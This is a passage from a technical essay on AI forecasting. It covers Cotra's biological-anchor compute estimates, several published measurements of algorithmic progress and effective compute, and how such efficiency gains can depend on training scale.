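| Anchor | Biological quantity | 2020 FLOP per biological FLOP | Median requirement | Probability |
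|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 FLOP | About 1,000 | 10^27, later 10^28 | 5% |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10^8 bytes | No direct rate | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | About 1 | 10^41 | 10% |

**Lifetime.** A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. If 2020 algorithms learned as much per FLOP as the brain does, training a transformative model would have taken only about three times as much computation as training GPT-3. Cotra thought they learned far less per FLOP than a child does. GPT-3's training was equivalent to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar's to 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She therefore multiplied the estimate by 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", to get 10^27 FLOP.

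Cotra then raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10^28 FLOP using non-biological evidence. If 10^23 FLOP had been enough, DeepMind could have trained a transformative model for the price of AlphaStar, about $1 million. Companies could have afforded much larger runs if they had expected them to be so profitable. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, which removed about 30 percent of the anchor's distribution. This was her most direct evidence of what the algorithms of 2020 could do.

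Some people would give the lifetime anchor more weight. A comment under *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argues that learning within a lifetime is a much better analogy for training than evolution is. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how many FLOP of training are needed to match one FLOP of lifetime learning in the brain. GPT-3 was trained on a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, which is a reason to think the ratio was well above one.

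**Genome.** Evolution adjusted a genome of about 750 million bytes that guides the growth of a brain, rather than adjusting each synapse separately. Cotra therefore kept F at 10^16, set P to 7.5 × 10^8 and used horizons of 1 to 32 years. The result is in 2020 FLOP only if a 2020 research team could have designed such a model. The model would perform about 13 million FLOP per parameter each subjective second, compared with 30 in her neural-network cases. Cotra doubted that anyone could design it without understanding how genes build a brain.

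Cotra found it more plausible that the genome indicates how many long lessons an ordinary network would need, but the evidence from 2020 counted against that too. By her formula, training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million. (This assumes a one-hour horizon, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters; her printed equation uses 10^11 parameters, which does not give her answer.) If the number of long lessons depended on the genome, which is about the same size in mice and humans, the cost would be under $3 million, and someone would probably have done it already. Alexander objects that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome 50 times as large as a human's, and that much of any genome has nothing to do with intelligence.

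**Evolution.** Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive and the computation that each performed:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Effectively all of the animals are nematodes, tiny worms with very small nervous systems. Today's humans together perform nearly as many FLOP/s as the worms, but humans did not exist for most of that time.

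For this anchor, Cotra used an exchange rate of about one, although she gave good reasons to think that 2020 algorithms would do better. AlphaStar's training run used about 10^23 FLOP, as much as evolution used in a hundredth of a second. If a FLOP were worth the same in both cases, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. Researchers could also use smaller populations and clearer tests of ability than nature did. Cotra left the figure at 10^41 FLOP partly to offset computation the total might omit, such as that needed to simulate the chemistry of early animals.

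One of those possible omissions is the computation needed to simulate an environment. Animals evolved in a world that responded to their actions, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating that world as well as the brains. Cotra's formula has no term for the environment. She argued that the computation it needs is negligible for a model trained on text or images, and that in video games the agent and the game need roughly similar amounts. Those arguments suit the neural-network cases better than a rerun of evolution.

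Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected estimates of how much computation simulating the environment would add. One critic's figures range from 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP or more, too little to affect a total of 10^41. Simulating every molecule on Earth would take 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up partly because the answer would no longer depend on what evolution actually did.

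The computation needed to simulate the environment depends heavily on which animals need a detailed world. Suppose a developer used 10^25 FLOP/s for the environment, as much as for the brains. Divided among 10^21 worms, that is 10^4 FLOP/s each, too little for even a crude simulation. But if only about 10 billion human-sized creatures needed a detailed world, each would get 10^15 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics according to one commenter's estimate.

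Simulating the environment also complicates the unit, because better learning algorithms reduce the computation needed to train the model but not the computation needed to simulate weather or muscles. If simulation were a large part of the total, a forecaster could not convert the whole sum with one rate of algorithmic progress and would have to estimate progress in simulation software separately.

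Ahuja and Schmidt proposed estimating evolution's computation from energy instead. Ege Erdil had obtained 10^45 FLOP by converting the energy that Earth received from the Sun at the physical limit for erasing information. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that limit with the rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and with the rate for a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40. They consider both figures upper bounds because most organisms compute less per unit of energy than humans do.

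The result's closeness to Cotra's 10^41 provides less support than it seems to, because the result depends on counting only a tiny part of the solar energy that reached Earth, and a different choice could move it by orders of magnitude. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, 6 × 10^40 FLOP corresponds to about 10^27 joules, roughly the sunlight that reaches Earth in two centuries. Earth has received about a million times more in the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons. The method also relies on the estimate of brain FLOP/s. It does not help estimate the exchange rate, because it measures what evolution may have computed, not how much of that a 2020 algorithm would need to repeat.

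### Is brain size a reasonable prior?

A network with ten times the brain's FLOP/s might still perform nothing like a brain. Evolution and human researchers search for designs in different ways, and a design that one finds with little computation may take the other a great deal. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay took this to be his main point. On this view, Cotra has to show that the two searches are related before she can use one to predict the other.

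Cotra accepted that the conversion could fail. The training methods of 2020 might produce only mediocre models at any scale, or the right model might need to be far larger than a brain. She thought there was an 80 percent chance that the computation in her long-horizon case, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone else might put the chance at one in three.

Cotra defends brain size as a starting assumption that other evidence can then correct. A forecaster who ignores the brain has to find some other reason to prefer 10^16 FLOP per subjective second to 10^10 or 10^25. Christiano's comparisons give this some support, since he found the gaps between evolved and engineered systems surprisingly small and consistent. Researchers can also study brains and borrow from them, so their search is not wholly independent of evolution's. Karnofsky listed several caveats but called Cotra's forecast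 the most informative he knew for transformative AI.

People could also check the assumption against existing models. By Cotra's reckoning, it implied that the largest models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She thought this was "not obviously inconsistent" with what they could do, but that standard is easy to meet when nobody has a common scale for comparing language models with mice.

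The same calculation fails badly for the models of 2026. A dense model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, at 20 tokens per parameter, would have about 9 × 10^11 parameters and use about 5 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. After the tenfold allowance, that equals about half a mouse brain. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, yet their abilities clearly exceed those of half a mouse brain.

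This means a forecaster can't keep using the factor of ten as a fixed conversion rate between brains and machines. It doesn't refute Cotra's requirement, because she made that allowance for the architectures of 2020 and expected later ones to need less. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* likewise traces the forecast's largest error to the pace of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had researched very little.

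## Effective compute and how it is measured

To correct a forecast for algorithmic progress, a forecaster needs a value for G, the gain in efficiency that converts a later budget into 2020 FLOP. Physical compute is the FLOP that the hardware actually performs. Multiplying it by the gain gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × G

The efficiency gain compares current algorithms with a reference algorithm, which can be a single older method or the usual methods of a base year. A developer who uses 10^26 FLOP with algorithms 20 times as efficient as those of 2020 has 2 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute relative to 2020. The figure would be lower relative to 2024, so an amount of effective compute is hard to interpret without its reference. A budget in 2020 FLOP is effective compute with 2020 as the base year.

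*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes the underlying assumption as Y = F(AC). Y is a measure of capability (in this paper, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time), A is the same multiplier as G, C is training compute, and F can be almost any smooth function. If the equation holds, capability depends only on the product AC, so a developer who doubles efficiency and halves the FLOP gets an equally capable model.

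The compute-equivalent gain of a single technique is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without the technique. A technique that halves the computation needed to reach a given loss has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

### Two curves and the distance between them

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains the idea with a chart. The horizontal axis shows training compute, with each step a tenfold increase, and the vertical axis shows capability. One curve shows the capability that the old algorithms reach with each amount of compute. The curve for better algorithms lies further to the left because they need less compute to reach the same capability. The horizontal distance between the curves is the gain in efficiency, and the vertical distance is the extra capability that the new algorithms get from the same amount of compute.

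Suppose the old algorithms score 50 points on some test with 10^24 FLOP and gain 10 points with every tenfold increase. The new ones score 56 with 10^24 FLOP. To reach 56, the old algorithms would need another 0.6 of a tenfold step:

10^24 × 10^0.6 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 4. If the two curves are parallel, a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with the new algorithms has 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute and scores 66, the same score the old algorithms would reach with 4 × 10^25 physical FLOP.

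The answer depends on the slope of the old curve as well as on the improvement. If the old algorithms gained only 5 points per tenfold increase in computation, the same six-point improvement would be equivalent to using 10^1.2, or about 16, times as much computation. Anyone who starts from an improvement in scores has to estimate that slope, and much of the disagreement between published figures comes from these estimates.

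The curves need not be parallel. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse: the extra computation that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance, and the computation that 2024 algorithms save in matching 2020 performance. These are equal only if the horizontal distance between the curves is the same at both performance levels. For the chess programs Fritz and Stockfish, the distances differed greatly.

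### Retraining new networks to an old score

The simplest measurement is to train newer networks until they match an old result and count the FLOP. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On a standard collection of photographs called ImageNet, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, took public code for later networks, trained each from scratch and noted when it reached that score. The cost of each run was

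FLOP per image × images in the training set × passes through the training set

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half as many FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months over seven years, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Chips following the original Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

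These figures come from real training runs and need no assumed curve, but they are sensitive to small choices. Changing how quickly the learning rate fell during training often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on its final accuracy. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

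The rate of improvement also depends on the task. In translation, a 2017 transformer (the design behind today's language models) matched a 2014 system with 61 times less computation, so efficiency doubled every six months. In Go, DeepMind improved its own system's efficiency eightfold in about a year. Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing the Go result with the image result because it came from one group over a short time.

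They then combined their figure with an estimate that the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. By 2018 the gain at AlexNet's level was 25, so

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

was their estimate of the growth in effective compute. They had first thought of defining the term by what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of computation, which is close to the definition Cotra chose for 2020 FLOP, but decided that nobody could observe it. They settled on "scaling up" the models of 2012 with more computation, parameters and data and some tuning, but no cleverer changes.

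Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for this purpose. Retraining can only begin once a capability exists, so the figure leaves out whatever computation AlexNet saved compared with earlier methods. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much computation or more. Their 44-fold gain also leaves out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of each chip, which is convenient for forecasters, who would normally count those savings under hardware.

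### Fitting scaling laws to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided retraining by collecting results that other people had already published. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose perplexity was known on one of three standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the scaling law in which parameters and data become more useful each year:

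L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(n × t)

D_eff = D × e^(d × t)

Here t is the number of years since the base year, and n and d are the yearly growth rates of the usefulness of a parameter and a token. The preferred version omits irreducible loss, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. The fitted rate is about 0.99 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain each year, which most writers round to three.

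The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar middle estimate of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated a total algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. The 22,000 figure is much less certain than the yearly rate. If the compute required halves every 8.4 months, the gain is 7,400-fold over nine years and 20,000-fold over ten. The ends of the confidence interval give nine-year gains of 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues also note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Nobody in 2014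 trained a language model with nearly as much compute as was used in 2023, so the data contain no old model of that size for comparison.

The same method can estimate the gain from a single invention. It put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over earlier designs at 7.2, or about two years of progress at the average rate, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 61 was for a different task and compared the transformer with a single 2014 system, so both numbers can be right.

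The fit cannot easily separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation because developers introduced both at once. If every new model had better algorithms and ten times the computation, no statistical method could determine which of the two had lowered the loss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares such estimates to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. G likewise includes every cause that the analyst did not measure separately, along with any errors in the estimates of training compute.

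The formula also assumes, falsely, that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. According to the essay from Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times the true rate. It could also make the estimate too low.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Perplexity on old collections of text says little about whether a model can write software or do mathematics, and most tests of those skills become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* from Epoch AI gets a longer record by combining 38 benchmarks into a capability index, a single score fitted to each model's results. The formula is

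benchmark score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 100 percent, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50. Fitted to 1,324 results from 179 models, the index gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

The gain in efficiency then comes from a straight line relating capability to the natural logarithm of training compute, F:

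C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is what extra computation buys with unchanged algorithms, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in computation adds about 0.39 points. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore

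e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This is the sixfold rate used in earlier sections. It depends heavily on k, which comes from just 12 models. The first two generations of Llama give fivefold and fourfold gains, but Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain because its larger models improved less with extra computation. Given the statistical uncertainty in each estimate, the gain could be anywhere from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

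Other ways of analysing the same data also give different estimates. Estimating k from all the models at once gives a gain of only about threefold a year. This is probably too low, because later models had better algorithms as well as more computation, so a single line fitted to all the models overstates the effect of computation. A regression that includes each model's release date gives 20-fold a year, and following the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones gives ninefold.

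### Separating data from model design

Every estimate so far could include the effect of better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the two separately. For the years from 2019 to 2025 they took published model recipes, running from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and public collections of training text. A recipe covers the network's design, the rule that adjusts its parameters and the training settings. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. (They could not compare pretraining losses, because each model had learned from different text.)

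At 10^19 FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two hardly interacted. Fixed effects for recipe and dataset, added together, accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores, so a new recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. If the gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and data accounts for about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

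The improvement in data is easy to believe. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection draws on far more of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

The same split is much less certain for large models, since the biggest training runs use about ten million times more computation than these. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. A developer who filters aggressively has to repeat the same text many times, which works less well. They also think new model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP cannot detect.

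The split affects how far a measured trend might continue. A trend that depended on better filtering of web text would slow once developers had filtered it about as well as they could, unless synthetic text from other models could replace web text. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a more basic problem. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only the student's training, that is a gain of more than 30-fold, but the student could not have existed without the teacher. According to the essay from Epoch AI, the definition of effective compute partly fails for distillation. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, a true gain in efficiency would let a developer train a better model with the same compute. Distillation lets the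 developer match the existing model with less compute, but spending 10^25 FLOP on it would not produce a model better than the teacher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out known distilled models for this reason. Including them lowers the result from sixfold to fivefold. This small change provides limited reassurance, because developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model or how much synthetic text they used.

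Training after the pretraining stage raises a similar question about what to count. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded it, and Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. The gains from this later training may be large. Epoch AI collected estimates of 5- to 30-fold for individual post-training techniques, and of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests for the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. But few developers publish how much computation this stage takes, so nobody has a reliable yearly rate. The essay's best guess for all kinds of training together is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

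### Catching up with an existing model

The highest published rates measure only how quickly the computation needed to reach a capability falls after some model has first reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, studied models from 2023 to 2025. It used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

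For each of a series of scores, the author found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly saving in computation. The median saving across the scores was 16-fold. An average weighted toward the scores with better data was 1.76 orders of magnitude, or about 60-fold.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than the company's Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, and came out seven and a half months later. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold a year.

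A critic objected that a few inefficient models drove the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used so much computation to reach their scores that almost any competent successor would seem to show rapid progress. The critic proposed separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

The author reran the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the original claim was wrong. But removing two models had still changed the average noticeably, and the slopes for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so the median is the safer figure. A similar analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* produced rates from 2 to 400, with a median of 10. Epoch AI gives an example of how extreme rates arise. GPT-5 came out a month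 after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the computation, which as a trend would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold a year.

The critic gave other reasons to think the rate was too high. Developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and the questions may have leaked into those models' training text. Many later models also reason at length before answering, which reduces the training compute needed but uses more at runtime. Even so, the two made similar predictions for the year after September 2025. The author predicted a 20-fold saving at one score and the critic about 13-fold, and both thought threefold was too low for catching up.

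*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence on how leaders and followers differ. It relates the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by the whole field was 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

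The computation needed for a low score of 15 percent fell much faster. After January 2023 it dropped 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Over the 26 months to the end of the data, those drops average about 6-fold and 60-fold per year. Changing which developers are included therefore reproduces much of the difference between the published estimates within a single dataset.

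At the top of the range, Mertens and colleagues found that computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model of the last period, GPT-4.5, used about 5,000 times as much computation as the best model of the first, and it was inefficient even by OpenAI's standards. The data end in early 2025. Physical compute probably explains less of the progress after that date, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

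Efficiency also varied widely between developers. DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft is known for small models trained largely on synthetic text, so part of its advantage probably comes from computation that went into the models that generated the text. Even within one company, after adjusting for release dates, the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much from each FLOP as the least efficient tenth. These differences are too large for any single "algorithm of 2024" to serve as a reference.

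### Why the published rates differ

The table converts the main results to yearly rates. Its last column applies each rate to the simplified forecast from the beginning, where the gap to close is four orders of magnitude and spending and cheaper hardware together contribute 0.9 doublings a year.

| Study | What it holds fixed | Period | Gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
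| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Perplexity on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro score | 2022–2025 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Epoch AI, capability index | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 6 | 3.8 |
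| MIRI, median | Score already reached by another model | 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Score already reached by another model | 2023–2025 | 60 | 2.0 |

The rates tend to rise down the table as the studies become more recent and include more kinds of improvement. Progress may have sped up, but the table can't show that, because the methods changed along with the dates. Patel and Han's data run to 2025 but give one of the lowest rates, because they trained only small models with public methods and no post-training. The gain can also grow with the size of the training run. At the performance that transformers reach with just 10^15 FLOP, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of only about eightfold from all the inventions it tested.

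The choice of capability can matter as much as the choice of method. Measuring progress on ImageNet by retraining networks to AlexNet's score gave a doubling time of 16 months, while fitting scaling laws to published results gave 9 months. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, changing only the target accuracy can change the halving time by a factor of ten. When Mertens and colleagues switched from MMLU-Pro to a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

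If developers train for the benchmarks, measured progress will exceed real progress. Epoch AI tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the first group, which at the average slope is equivalent to doubling computation. Random groupings of benchmarks often produce a difference at least that large, so training for benchmarks seems unlikely to explain a sixfold yearly rate of progress. However, the comparison wouldn't reveal a weakness that all benchmarks share.

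Falling prices are a poor substitute for any of these measurements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites declines of 9- to 900-fold a year in the price of using a model of fixed capability. These declines also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and training small models for longer so that they cost less to run. After an adjustment for hardware, the algorithmic part is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining. A forecaster who used the raw decline as G and also counted cheaper chips would count the hardware gains twice.

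The right rate depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know when a small company could reproduce today's best model needs the catch-up rate, including distillation, because the company can learn from existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites the whole range from 3 to 60. It warns that rapid gains would force regulators to keep lowering any threshold set in FLOP, and could eventually make dangerous training possible on clusters too small to monitor.

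The date of the first transformative model depends on progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy. Sixfold a year is the most relevant published rate because it tracks the most capable models, covers recent years and excludes known distillation. It is also one of the least certain, so a forecaster who uses it should include the range from 1 to 50 as well as the central value.

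## When a single conversion factor fails

Even a range as wide as 1 to 50 assumes that one factor converts physical compute into effective compute for every training run in a given year. That is true only if the curves for the old and new algorithms are parallel. If the new curve is steeper, a developer with more compute gets a larger gain from the same algorithm. An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute.

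### Two power laws that meet at 10^18 FLOP

Suppose an old and a new algorithm perform equally well with 10^18 FLOP. As compute, C, grows, the removable part of the loss falls as a power of C, with an exponent of 0.05 for the old algorithm and 0.06 for the new one:

old: removable loss = k × (C/10^18)^(−0.05)

new: removable loss = k × (C/10^18)^(−0.06)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the old algorithm needs to match the new one:

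C_old/10^18 = (C_new/10^18)^(0.06 ÷ 0.05) = (C_new/10^18)^1.2

gain = C_old ÷ C_new = (C_new/10^18)^0.2

| FLOP used by the new algorithm | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.25 |
| 10^18 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 25 |
| 10^28 | 100 |

A researcher who tested the new algorithm with 10^15 FLOP would find it four times less efficient than the old one, but with 10^21 FLOP would find it four times more efficient. The ratio also depends on which algorithm's compute the researcher holds fixed. With 10^25 FLOP, the new algorithm matches an old run that used about 25 times as much compute. But to match an old run of 10^25 FLOP, the new algorithm needs 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is only about 15 times less.

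The error can be large in a forecast. Suppose a transformative model would take 10^30 FLOP with the old algorithm. A forecaster who measured a gain of 4 at 10^21 FLOP would expect the new algorithm to need 2.5 × 10^29. But the gain at 10^30 FLOP is 100, so the new algorithm would need only 10^28. At the simplified forecast's rate of 0.9 doublings a year, overestimating the requirement by a factor of 25 makes the predicted date about five years too late.

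The gain can also grow without any new algorithms, as training runs get larger. If the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, the gain in this example would rise by a third each year, and plotting it by date would make it look like steady algorithmic progress.

### From LSTMs to transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, revised November 2026) looks for this effect in the history of language models. The researchers began with ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time. They replaced one component of a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

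| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each step of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer non-linear function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

None of these comes close to explaining the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. The team therefore trained and compared three designs across a range of scales: a modern transformer, a "Retro" transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before transformers. An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, while a transformer compares each token directly with earlier ones.

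The reducible loss of each design fell as a power of compute, with fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The two transformers therefore improve at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. The modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

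By the same algebra as in the previous example, these exponents imply a gain proportional to C^0.39, since 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1 is about 0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. A gain of 6 at 10^15 FLOP would grow to about 8,000 at 10^23 FLOP.

The other large scale-dependent improvement came from changing the balance between model size and training data, which required no new design. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most additional compute to enlarge the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching. It gives almost no gain near 10^19 FLOP, 1.2-fold at 10^20, about 7-fold at 10^23 and about 46-fold at 10^25.

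Combining their measurements with published estimates, they put the total gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold. The change from LSTMs to transformers trained in Kaplan's proportions contributed 846-fold, and correcting those proportions contributed nearly tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 91 percent of the total. For 2012 to 2023, the total is 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, and scale-dependent changes account for 89 percent of it. This total falls short of Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of about three. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations might explain the difference.

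These totals rest on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. In a sensitivity test, the team changed the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent in either direction. The total gain by 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860, around a central figure of 3,360. (This central figure is itself only half of the 6,930 in their main analysis.)

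Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but not LSTMs. The evidence that transformers benefit more from scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular gain at 10^23 FLOP.

### Improvements that also help small runs

Scale-dependence matters for export controls because an improvement that works at any scale can help a developer who cannot buy more chips. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided improvements into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They estimated from published results that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts models a 7- to 11-fold gain, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent techniques gave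 smaller gains, about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network.

They then tested several techniques in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Technique | Class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
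| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention saves time by moving less data around the chip, but barely changes the number of FLOP. Multi-query attention saves memory when the model runs, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

The techniques labelled compute-dependent did better in the larger model, as the team expected. But the gains from the "compute-independent" techniques shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half. If that continued, these techniques would contribute little to a frontier run. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The team also stopped each run after 50,000 steps, whereas training the full-size model to completion takes about 600,000.

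The figures of 0.93 and 0.96 are also doubtful. In the larger model, both techniques reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition each gain should be at least 1.

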